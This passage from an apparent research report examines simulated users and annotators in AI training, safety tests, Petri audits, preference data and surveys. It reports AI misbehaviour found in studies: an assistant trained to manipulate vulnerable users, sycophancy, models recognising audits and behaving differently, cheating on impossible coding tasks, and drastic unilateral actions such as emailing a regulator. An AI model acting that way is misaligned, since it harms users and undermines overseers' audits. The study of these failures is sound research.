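#### Who put the vulnerability there

The researchers wrote the simulated users' vulnerability into the experiment twice, in the profiles and in the instructions for rating replies. With only the independent users, the same training would presumably have given the assistant no reason to encourage harmful habits. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training can do if such vulnerable users exist, but it cannot show how common they are or whether real ones behave this way.

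Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take harmful advice then have a good experience. They argue that only a small minority of real users need to reward harmful replies for the result to hold. That is plausible, and the 2 percent experiment supports it. But a company that used typical, sensible simulated users would not have found the problem.

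### Rare users and the size of a test

If 2 percent of real users are vulnerable, a test on 100 randomly chosen users has about a 13 percent chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The table gives the same calculation for rarer cases.

| Share of users who are vulnerable | Chance that 100 test users include none | Test users needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
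| 2 percent | 0.13 | 149 |
| 1 in 300 | 0.72 | 898 |
| 0.2 percent | 0.82 | 1,497 |
| None | 1 | No number is enough |

The figure of 1 in 300 comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This is only a rough guide, because it counts conversations rather than people, and someone in a crisis will not necessarily reward a harmful reply.

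The third row describes a simulator that produces vulnerable users at a tenth of the 2 percent rate. That problem is easy to solve, since 1,497 simulated users cost little. The last row describes a simulator that never produces such a user, so a larger sample only makes a false result look more certain.

A tester who includes one vulnerable user can still miss a failure by looking only at averages. A failure that affects 2 percent of users adds at most 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

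Because vulnerable users are rare, developers can make half of the simulated users vulnerable and report results for that group separately. This is an advantage of simulation, since recruiting hundreds of people in a crisis would be difficult and ethically doubtful. But it works only for vulnerabilities that the developers think of. A test with gullible users might not have exposed the assistant that targeted people who liked red.

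### Approval from real users

A few months after the experiment by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI had a similar problem with feedback from real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

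One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so this case, unlike the experiment, does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

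OpenAI tested the update on a small number of real users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Its automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Replacing simulated users with real ones would not have prevented this, because the mistake was to treat users' approval as a sign that the model was doing well.

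Sharma and colleagues found the same tension in users' ratings of Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to let Claude make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this. In some of these, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that others were secretly persecuting them. This is direct evidence that real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them, although people who give ratings may differ from those who don't.

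Neither company reports that a released model singled out vulnerable users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. An average approval rate would not reveal such a model, because most users would still get good answers and the few it manipulated would give it high ratings.

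## Safety tests: can simulated users be dishonest, malicious or stubborn?

The training experiment with vulnerable users needed simulated people who rewarded bad advice. Other safety tests need simulated users who cause the trouble themselves. A shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds needs to know how the agent responds when a customer lies about what they are owed. A company worried that its assistant gives in too easily needs a simulated user who keeps insisting on a mistake.

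The models that play dishonest, malicious or stubborn users have usually been trained to be helpful and harmless, so they may refuse the role or play it too mildly. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users' tendency to be overly cooperative "benevolence bias".

### Playing immoral characters

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how faithfully 18 model versions play characters from fiction. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

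S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest single severity and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times, with inconsistencies of severity 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Villains score 0.59 lower than paragons, or roughly one extra minor inconsistency per character. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists. This matters for safety tests because a customer who lies to get a refund is closer to an egoist than to a villain.

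The models also tended to replace deceit with crude aggression. When Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming rulers, it turned a scene of manipulation into a shouting match with insults and threats. An agent would probably recognise such a user more easily than a plausible liar.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains, but their evidence is mixed. The four Claude versions, which they consider strongly safety-trained, ranked between 10th and 16th at playing villains. However, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse than all of them. Negative traits led to larger average deductions than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), yet loyal paragons lost as many points as manipulative egoists. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would test the explanation better.

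### Difficult and dishonest customers

Some users make an agent's job harder without breaking any rules. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. The table shows how often three agents completed 157 tasks from τ-bench.

| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1 mini (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
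|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 41.7 | 36.8 | 18.5 |
| Wanders off the subject | 39.5 | 32.3 | 14.7 |
| Impatient | 45.1 | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| Sends incomplete messages | 45.4 | 39.3 | 16.4 |

Simulated customers who wandered off the subject hurt performance the most, while angry customers made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. Developers may therefore learn less from making simulated customers ruder than from making them harder to follow.

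How the researchers produced the behaviour also mattered. The simplest method is to describe it in the prompt. Shim and colleagues instead used separate programs and model calls to insert complaints, add digressions and cut messages short. On a second set of tasks, about travel and restaurant bookings, they combined two kinds of difficult behaviour at a time. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell by an average of 5 points with the prompt alone and by 12 points with the more elaborate method, which human judges preferred about 70 percent of the time. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found that people were nearly twice as likely to mistake simulated users for humans after the researchers varied traits such as scepticism and frustration.

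The difficult customers were still partly idealized, because the researchers reran any conversation in which the customer had not given all the essential information. A customer could ramble or shout but always provided details such as the travel date. The study also had no real difficult customers for comparison.

The effect on training was larger. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative customers completed 91.6 percent of booking tasks with such customers, but 61.2 percent with customers who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult customers to the training data raised the 61.2 percent to 85.7 percent.

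#### Customers who want what policy forbids

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated customers who try to get something a shop's policy forbids. It started with 17 dishonest tasks and 23 matching honest ones, then varied the names and orders to produce 153 dishonest and 207 honest versions. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customers, and six models took turns as the agent. The agent failed if it took a forbidden action or did not complete the permitted alternative, where one existed.

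The agents failed on between 28 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) and 48 percent (Mistral Large 3) of the dishonest tasks. The published scores imply that when the agents correctly refused a dishonest request, they completed between 90 and 99 percent of the matching honest requests. A test with only honest customers could therefore make these agents look almost faultless.

The simulated customers caused an average failure rate of 39 percent when they followed a plan written by the researchers, but only 20 percent when the same model had the same aim and had to work out its own approach. A developer who only told a model to be a dishonest customer would have underestimated the agents' failure rate by about half.

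GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to play the dishonest customer, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues discarded those conversations. But their counts imply that refusals and technical faults together removed only 8 of the 918 conversations planned for the main test. This model's lack of skill was a far bigger problem than its refusals. Nobody has run the same tasks with real people trying to cheat, so it is unclear which failure rate is closer to what a shop would experience.

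General quality scores are little help in finding simulated users who are too lenient. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested three sets of measures besides the User-Sim Index, and the combined scores on those three sets were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for normal ones.

### Audits in which a model plays the user

Developers also use simulated users to look for bad behaviour in a new model before its release. Petri, a tool Anthropic published in October 2025, does this with three models. A researcher gives the auditor model a short instruction, for example to find out whether the audited model flatters people. The auditor invents a situation, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the audited model uses, while the audited model responds as it would to a real user. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess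 every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An audited model may behave better if it recognises that the conversation is a test. The simplest check is to count how often it writes that it suspects a test, but this misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured a "realism win rate". A copy of the audited model was shown one audit and one real conversation from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and asked which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the audit, so 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart.

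| Audited model | Win rate, ordinary audits (%) | Win rate, refined audits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |

In the refined audits, the auditor drafted several versions of each step, and copies of the audited model criticised them and picked the most realistic. The audits were still easy to identify. Models probably recognise tests less often than these figures suggest, since a model that can spot an audit when asked may not notice it unprompted.

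Rating one conversation at a time gives a much more favourable impression. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had judge models rate the realism of Petri's audits from 1 to 10. The average rating was between 7.4 and 8.7 in eight of the ten combinations of models and behaviours.

#### What gives the simulated user away

In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a tool that imitates real users' writing raised the win rate of the user's first message from 23 to 47 percent, but it did not make whole audits more realistic. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour less often in its written reasoning (7 percent of the time instead of 21), but it still often mentioned the harmful subject and the tidy way the story developed. People in a crisis rarely present their problems in such a neat order, so the tidiness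 is a fault in the simulation. The judge also treated real conversations about harmful subjects as suspicious, so the harmful subject may not be a fault in the simulation.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) makes a similar distinction between clues that a test needs, such as access to sensitive information, and avoidable ones, such as implausible behaviour by the user. Rewriting the scenarios and filtering out implausible steps reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3 percent for Claude models. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, so a better score after such changes does not necessarily mean a better model.

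In the experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, refined audits found more concerning behaviour than ordinary audits did in three of the four models, and less in GPT-5.5. Simulated users in the ordinary audits often announced a harmful aim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The model went along more often when the refined audits made the harm less obvious, which fits the finding that models play wrongdoers too crudely. GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits no longer produced the situations in which it had taken drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator.

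Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had the auditor continue them. The judge preferred the results to other real sessions 42 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the original sessions and 29 percent for audits built from scratch. Only 5 of 900 audits contained any sign that the audited model suspected a test. A real beginning clearly helps, but this is weaker evidence that the simulated user was convincing, because the judge also saw the real beginning and the auditor added at most three exchanges. The simulated users were also ordinary developers, who are easier to play than liars.

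Audit scores can depend heavily on the material the auditor receives. Slater and colleagues measured how much models cheated on impossible coding tasks. For one pair of auditor and audited model, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. For another pair, giving the auditor records of the audited model's behaviour on a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. In an earlier Anthropic project, real codebases, tools and system prompts raised the realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent without significantly changing how often models cheated. An audit can show that a behaviour is possible, but its score is a poor estimate of how often real users will encounter it.

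### Pushback in real conversations

Tests of sycophancy often have a simulated user object to an assistant's answer, to see whether the assistant gives in. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares such objections with those of real people. The study uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A language model wrote its own version of the user's next message. Another model then labelled each real and simulated message as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

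The main comparison covers 1,777 conversations in which both the real and the simulated user replied. Here, the effect gap measures the change from an endorsement to a challenge.

| User | Pushback after a challenge (%) | Pushback after an endorsement (%) | Level gap (points) | Effect gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5 | 8.2 | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 | +12.8 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 | +15.9 | −4 |
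| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 | +26.1 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 | +18.2 | +8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 | −5.0 | −5 |

GPT-6 Luna objected as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. The other simulators came closer to the effect seen in real people, although Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations. Every simulator except Claude Haiku 4.5 objected more often than people did, so these simulated users are not too agreeable in general, unlike many of the simulated customers.

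#### Correctness instead of disagreement

To find out what Luna was reacting to, Huang had a model judge whether the assistant's position was correct.

| Assistant's reply | Real pushback (%) | Luna's pushback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real people mostly reacted to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna mostly reacted to whether it was right. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong. Luna's behaviour is idealized if the standard is knowledge, but it makes Luna a poor stand-in for someone with a mistaken belief.

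Luna also claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request after 21.2 percent of challenges, compared with 5.7 percent for people. A language model read 40 of these messages and classified about half as insisting on the original position. If between 30 and 50 percent of all such messages count as pushback, the effect gap shrinks from −12 points to between −8 and −5, and it disappears if all of them count. Luna's much stronger reaction to incorrect replies remains under every definition of pushback.

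Other details make the exact size of the gap uncertain. Huang did not plan the analysis of correctness in advance, and no person labelled the messages. The main judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, belongs to the same family as Luna, so a reply it marks as incorrect may be one that Luna would also mark as incorrect. On samples of 100 conversations, the effect gap was also negative with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but it was +2 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

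Showing Luna real users' reactions to similar replies made it push back less often, but did not make its pushback more sensitive to whether the assistant disagreed. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. This reduced its pushback from 56.6 to 41.3 percent when the assistant wrongly agreed with the user. But the rate hardly changed when the assistant wrongly disagreed (53.7 to 52.0 percent), so Luna was still checking facts.

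#### Consequences for tests of sycophancy

Giving in to an objection is sycophantic only if the objection is wrong. Suppose an assistant challenges 100 users and is itself wrong in 25 cases, close to the share that Huang's figures imply. At the rates above, real people would object to about 14 of the correct challenges and 6 of the incorrect ones, while Luna would object to about 16 correct and 12 incorrect ones. The assistant ought to change its mind after 43 percent of Luna's objections, compared with 29 percent of real people's. A test that counts every change of mind as sycophancy would penalize the assistant for correcting its mistakes. A test that counts only changes from right to wrong would avoid this error but could use fewer of the objections.

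The results for endorsements point to a more serious problem. An assistant can also be sycophantic by endorsing a false belief, and real users rarely object when it does. Luna objected more than half the time, which gives the assistant a chance to correct itself that it would not get in most real conversations. A test with such a user could miss conversations in which the user and the assistant reinforce each other's mistake over many turns.

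Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 may be better for testing whether an assistant can withstand disagreement, because they object much more after a challenge than after an endorsement. But after a challenge they object about twice as often as people do, so they would exaggerate how often users object in ordinary use. A developer can instead send a fixed objection, such as "Are you sure?", after every answer, right or wrong. To estimate how often the assistant gives in to real users, the developer would still have to weight the results by how often people object, which was about one time in five after the clear challenges in this study.

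## Preference data: simulated annotators and the disagreement they remove

Preference training combines many annotators' choices between pairs of answers, so the result depends partly on how much the annotators disagree. If simulated annotators agree with one another more than people do, an assistant trained on their choices can learn a one-sided preference even though each choice looks reasonable.

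### From comparisons to rewards

Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. This is the logistic function of the reward difference, so equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the best-fitting difference is ln(p / (1 − p)).

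*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with careful caveats. The reward for the direct answer is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If simulated annotators choose the direct answer 95 percent of the time, the difference is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, about seven times as large.

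Both groups have the same favourite, so a developer who compared only majority choices would find no error. But only 50 of 1,000 comparisons now favour caveats, instead of 400, and the spread ratio is 0.0475 / 0.24 = 0.20. A single model that always makes the same choice produces a 100/0 split. No finite reward difference fits that split, so the difference keeps growing until something else in the training stops it.

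The next stage of training can enlarge the majority further. As in the gift example, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its starting point. The table shows the best possible result for an assistant that initially gives each answer half the time.

| β | Direct answers after training on 60/40 labels (%) | Direct answers after training on 95/5 labels (%) |
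|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 98 | over 99.99 |

Strong optimization therefore almost eliminates the minority's preferred answer even when the labels record the human split accurately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this preference collapse. With simulated annotators, it happens sooner and is harder to correct. A developer with 60/40 labels can see that people disagree and choose a larger β, but if simulated annotators turn that split into 95/5, the developer can't tell a contested answer from a poor one.

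Even with accurate labels, the Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish 60 people who always want directness and 40 who never do from 100 people who all lean slightly towards it. Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), so developers can't tell whether the 40 care far more than the 60. Developers can also lose disagreement among real annotators by keeping only the majority's choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that models then earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the annotators agreed.

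### AlpacaFarm's artificial disagreement

AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation by Dubois and colleagues, was an early attempt to restore disagreement to simulated annotations. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another person. By that measure GPT-4 was a good substitute, but it was too consistent. A human annotation differed from the majority of three other human annotations 35 percent of the time, while a GPT-4 annotation differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 annotations only 10 percent of the time.

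They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models, using different prompts and examples. Two of the prompts told the model to prefer long or short answers. Individual choices differed from the pool's majority 26 percent of the time. For training, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the choices at random, which raised the disagreement to 43 percent.

This changed whether over-optimization appeared in the simulation. A reward model only approximates what annotators want, so with enough training an assistant begins to exploit its errors, and the reward keeps rising while annotators like the answers less. Dubois and colleagues saw this decline with human labels and with the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. A developer relying on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

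The random flips did not reproduce real differences of opinion. They turn a share p into 0.25 + 0.5p, so a 95/5 split becomes 72.5/27.5 and a unanimous choice becomes 75/25. This brings total disagreement closer to the human level, but it adds disagreement to every question, including those on which people agree. Over-optimization also seemed to appear with the flips alone, though it was strongest when they were combined with the 13 annotators. The simplest explanation is that noisy labels produce a worse reward model, whatever the source of the noise.

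The human comparison was also limited, because Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 candidate annotators who agreed with the researchers more than 70 percent of the time. This probably removed some careless raters, but it may also have removed people with unusual tastes.

Training on labels from the noisy pool, the more realistic simulated annotators, produced a worse assistant than training on the GPT-4 prompt's labels. People preferred the starting model's answers to those of an OpenAI reference model in 44 percent of comparisons. The share was 55 percent after training on human labels, 50 percent after training on the GPT-4 prompt's labels, and 43 percent after training on the pool's. The pool was better suited to predicting which training methods would work with people. Its ranking of methods and existing models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98, or 0.94 when limited to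 models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves.

### Participants and their twins

Simulated judgements now have many uses beyond training. Researchers use language models to decide which of two systems gives better answers, to label large collections of text, and to stand in for users in tests of personalisation. Standing in for users is especially demanding because personalisation only makes sense if people want different things.

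Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested it with people who had already described their preferences. In 2023, 1,500 participants from 75 countries had rated AI answers and written down how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which:

- the ordinary model;
- a model trained on the participants' pooled preferences;
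- a model trained on the same data with a small learned component for each person;
- a model that received a description of the person in its prompt.

Participants talked to all four models about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the models after each topic. GPT-4o then simulated a twin of each participant from the person's demographics and written statements. The twin ranked the models after reading the real person's conversations in one version of the experiment, and after holding its own in the other.

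| | Identified the person's favourite model (%) | Ranked the first model shown best (%) | Ranked the last model shown best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.8 | 24.1 | 28.6 |
| Twins reading real conversations | 40.1 | 33.8 | 15.0 |
| Twins holding their own conversations | 32.3 | 44.9 | 7.2 |

Within the same session, participants gave the same option their highest numerical rating and top ranking 68.8 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

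In aggregate, the twins closely matched people. Model strengths estimated from the twins' rankings correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with those estimated from people's rankings, although a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models. The twins that read real conversations swapped the top two models, but people's rankings did not clearly separate those two.

The twins were much worse at predicting individuals. Based on the odds Kirk and colleagues report, always naming the personalised model would have been right about a third of the time. The twins that held their own conversations did no better, so their profiles seem to have added little. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because even a perfect copy of a person might choose a different favourite after a different conversation. This problem doesn't apply to the twins that read the real conversations, but they still agreed with people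 much less often than people agreed with themselves.

Position bias helps explain how the averages could be right when so many individual judgements were wrong. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the models, so a preference for the first one shown mostly cancels out over many trials, but not for a single person.

The twins favoured longer and more sycophantic answers about as much as people did, so their judgements were not idealized in this respect. However, the twins that held their own conversations gave less weight than people did to whether a model tried to build a personal relationship.

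The twins were far less realistic as conversation partners. A language model rated their sycophancy at 3.41 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.18 for people, and their naturalness at 2.27, compared with 7.28. They tended to discuss general policy questions such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion and immigration. The twins' conversations were also much more alike than people's, especially about emotional wellbeing, so some of the variety was lost before the twins ranked any answers.

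The model also tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when a real user did, but less sycophantic when a twin did. A developer who tested only with twins could miss flattery that builds up between the model and real users.

*PRISM-X* also provides some evidence against the worry about pooled preferences. People rated the personalised model only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the pooled model, which was trained on everybody's preferences. Kirk and colleagues had thought that contradictory preferences might make the pooled model worse for each individual, but they found no such effect. One possible reason is that people with different preferences ask about different things, so a single model can adapt to the question instead of the person. But the pooled labels came from a diverse group of real people, so we can't tell from this result what happens when simulated annotators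 have already removed much of the disagreement.

### Writing style: opposite conclusions

Simulated users can also lead researchers to the wrong decision about a product. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) studied systems that infer a user's preferences from edits. The system summarised an article, the user revised the summary for an audience such as young children, and the system used the revisions to write the next summary. A good system's summaries should need fewer revisions over time.

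One system received the user's last five revisions as examples, and another kept a written list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both outperformed a non-learning system after a single revision. With human users, the example-based system showed no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The list-based system did improve, but all the participants who used it seemed only to delete sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded from the human experiment that neither method was worth the extra computation, whereas the simulation had suggested the opposite.

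GPT-4o edited more thoroughly and consistently than people did. Its revisions for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. Without a separate step to check whether a summary was already suitable, it rewrote summaries that needed no changes. The same model also wrote the summaries and inferred the editor's preferences, which probably made the task easier, though the study did not test a different model as the editor.

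The human result is weak evidence that the methods don't work. Only 30 of the 76 people recruited remained in the analysis, in groups of 8 to 13, and a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in groups that small. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged, although some real users would do the same. They found similar results with less strict exclusions. The study is better evidence that simulated users made the benefit look quicker and more certain than it was.

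### Predicting where people disagree

A simulated annotator that always votes with the majority would do less harm if a model could predict how people divide. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for hate speech, emotions in online comments, and preferences between chatbot answers. They tried models with 8 to 671 billion parameters in 60 set-ups.

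The method of asking made a large difference. Asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label nearly always worked better than having it label the item ten times and counting the answers. Developers who simulate a crowd of annotators by repeating the same question are therefore usually using the worse method.

The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. The last column is for small language models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels.

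| Contested items | Best result from prompting | Best result from training on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 18.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotion | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 15.6 | 13.8 |

Most of the models did little or no better on these items than a constant answer of "50 percent" would have. That answer would be wrong by at most 16.7 points, because between a third and two thirds of people chose the label on every item. The 9.4-point error for chatbot preferences may come from answers close to 50 percent, since on ordinary items the same small model could not predict which comparisons people would disagree about (a correlation of 0.003). The best prompted model reached 0.23. For hate speech, the correlations were higher, at 0.46 for prompting and 0.55 for training on human labels.

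On contested items, models trained to reason came closer to the human split than comparable conversational models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model treated annotators as ideal rule-followers who would all apply the labelling rules in the same objective way. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since conversational models usually improved when they wrote out their reasoning first. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority's label more reliably than predictions of the split on contested items.

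#### Safety and offence

Whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe is often a matter of judgement. *SimBench* (2025) gives an example from DICES, a collection of safety ratings, in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters in the United States and India judged whether anything about the reply was unsafe. On average, 72 people answered each question of this kind.

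Giving each simulated annotator a different age, gender or nationality might restore disagreement. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DICES and two collections of offensiveness ratings. Giving prompted models an annotator's profile hardly changed the accuracy of their predictions about that person. Accuracy stayed at about 59 percent, on a measure that weights offensive and inoffensive items equally, so that guessing would score 50. But when the researchers averaged the predictions over all annotators, the correlation with people's average judgement rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

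Wang and colleagues attribute this to small demographic effects. No single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement about an item, and two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. Individual differences outweigh such small effects in one person's answer but cancel out in an average. Demographic prompts can therefore improve estimates of a population's views, but most of the disagreement is between people with similar profiles.

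Using different models creates more variety than using different personas. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that giving models the writings and dissertations of individual experts produced little variation in the models' labels, while labels from different companies' models varied much more. Dubois and colleagues also found that most of the variety in their pool came from the underlying models. But variety among models does not necessarily match variety among people. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models disagree substantially about what is safe, while in *StereoTales* (2026) models typically agreed with one another more than people did about how harmful a stereotype was.

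### When simulated annotators are good enough

Some disagreement among annotators is only error. If some people label a photograph "cat" and others label it "dog", a consistent annotator that is usually right will produce better training data than one that reproduces their disagreement. Simulated annotators are also cheap enough to label material that nobody would pay people to read.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make a strong case for using simulated annotators in political science. The three researchers, doctoral students trained in political science, repeated classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy, and had 13 language models and 165 online workers do the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers agreed with one another at 0.61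 on the clearer tasks. All but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The online workers agreed with them less than the models did. The researchers had no training or practice in these tasks, so the results do not show how models compare with trained expert coders.

The models also disagreed with each other on many of the texts that divided the researchers. On the clearer tasks, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5 percent of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25 percent of the time when they were split. A panel of different models can therefore be used to find texts that need human attention. Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions, since rewriting the rules for one task raised the researchers' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64. Clearer rules are less likely to settle a disagreement about taste or values.

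*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide case by case whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with a model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35 percent) with the default prompt, and in 47 percent when each model used its best prompt. On a set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

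A model that passes preserves what annotators have in common, but may not preserve their differences. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's label increased agreement. Higher agreement helps when disagreement is error, but a model that always gave the majority label would also pass. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest either a stricter test that rejects models that raise agreement too much, or a separate test for each group of annotators.

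On the safety ratings in DICES, four models passed when Omar and colleagues treated all the annotators as one group: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma passed in all of them, and the other three failed for Latinx annotators.

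## Opinion surveys: samples of simulated respondents

When annotators disagree about a label, some of them may be wrong, but in an opinion survey the disagreement is what the researcher wants to measure. A poll on abortion has to show how many people hold each view, so a silicon sample can mislead even if its average answer is right.

### From a profile to an answer

Researchers usually build a silicon sample from the profiles of real survey respondents. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) sorted respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. For each group, they wrote a prompt that gave GPT-4 a persona, such as a male, Hispanic, Roman Catholic US citizen with a graduate degree, answering a survey in 2020. They then asked the survey's abortion question almost word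 for word, with numbered options ranging from a complete ban to free choice. To estimate national opinion, they weighted the groups by size.

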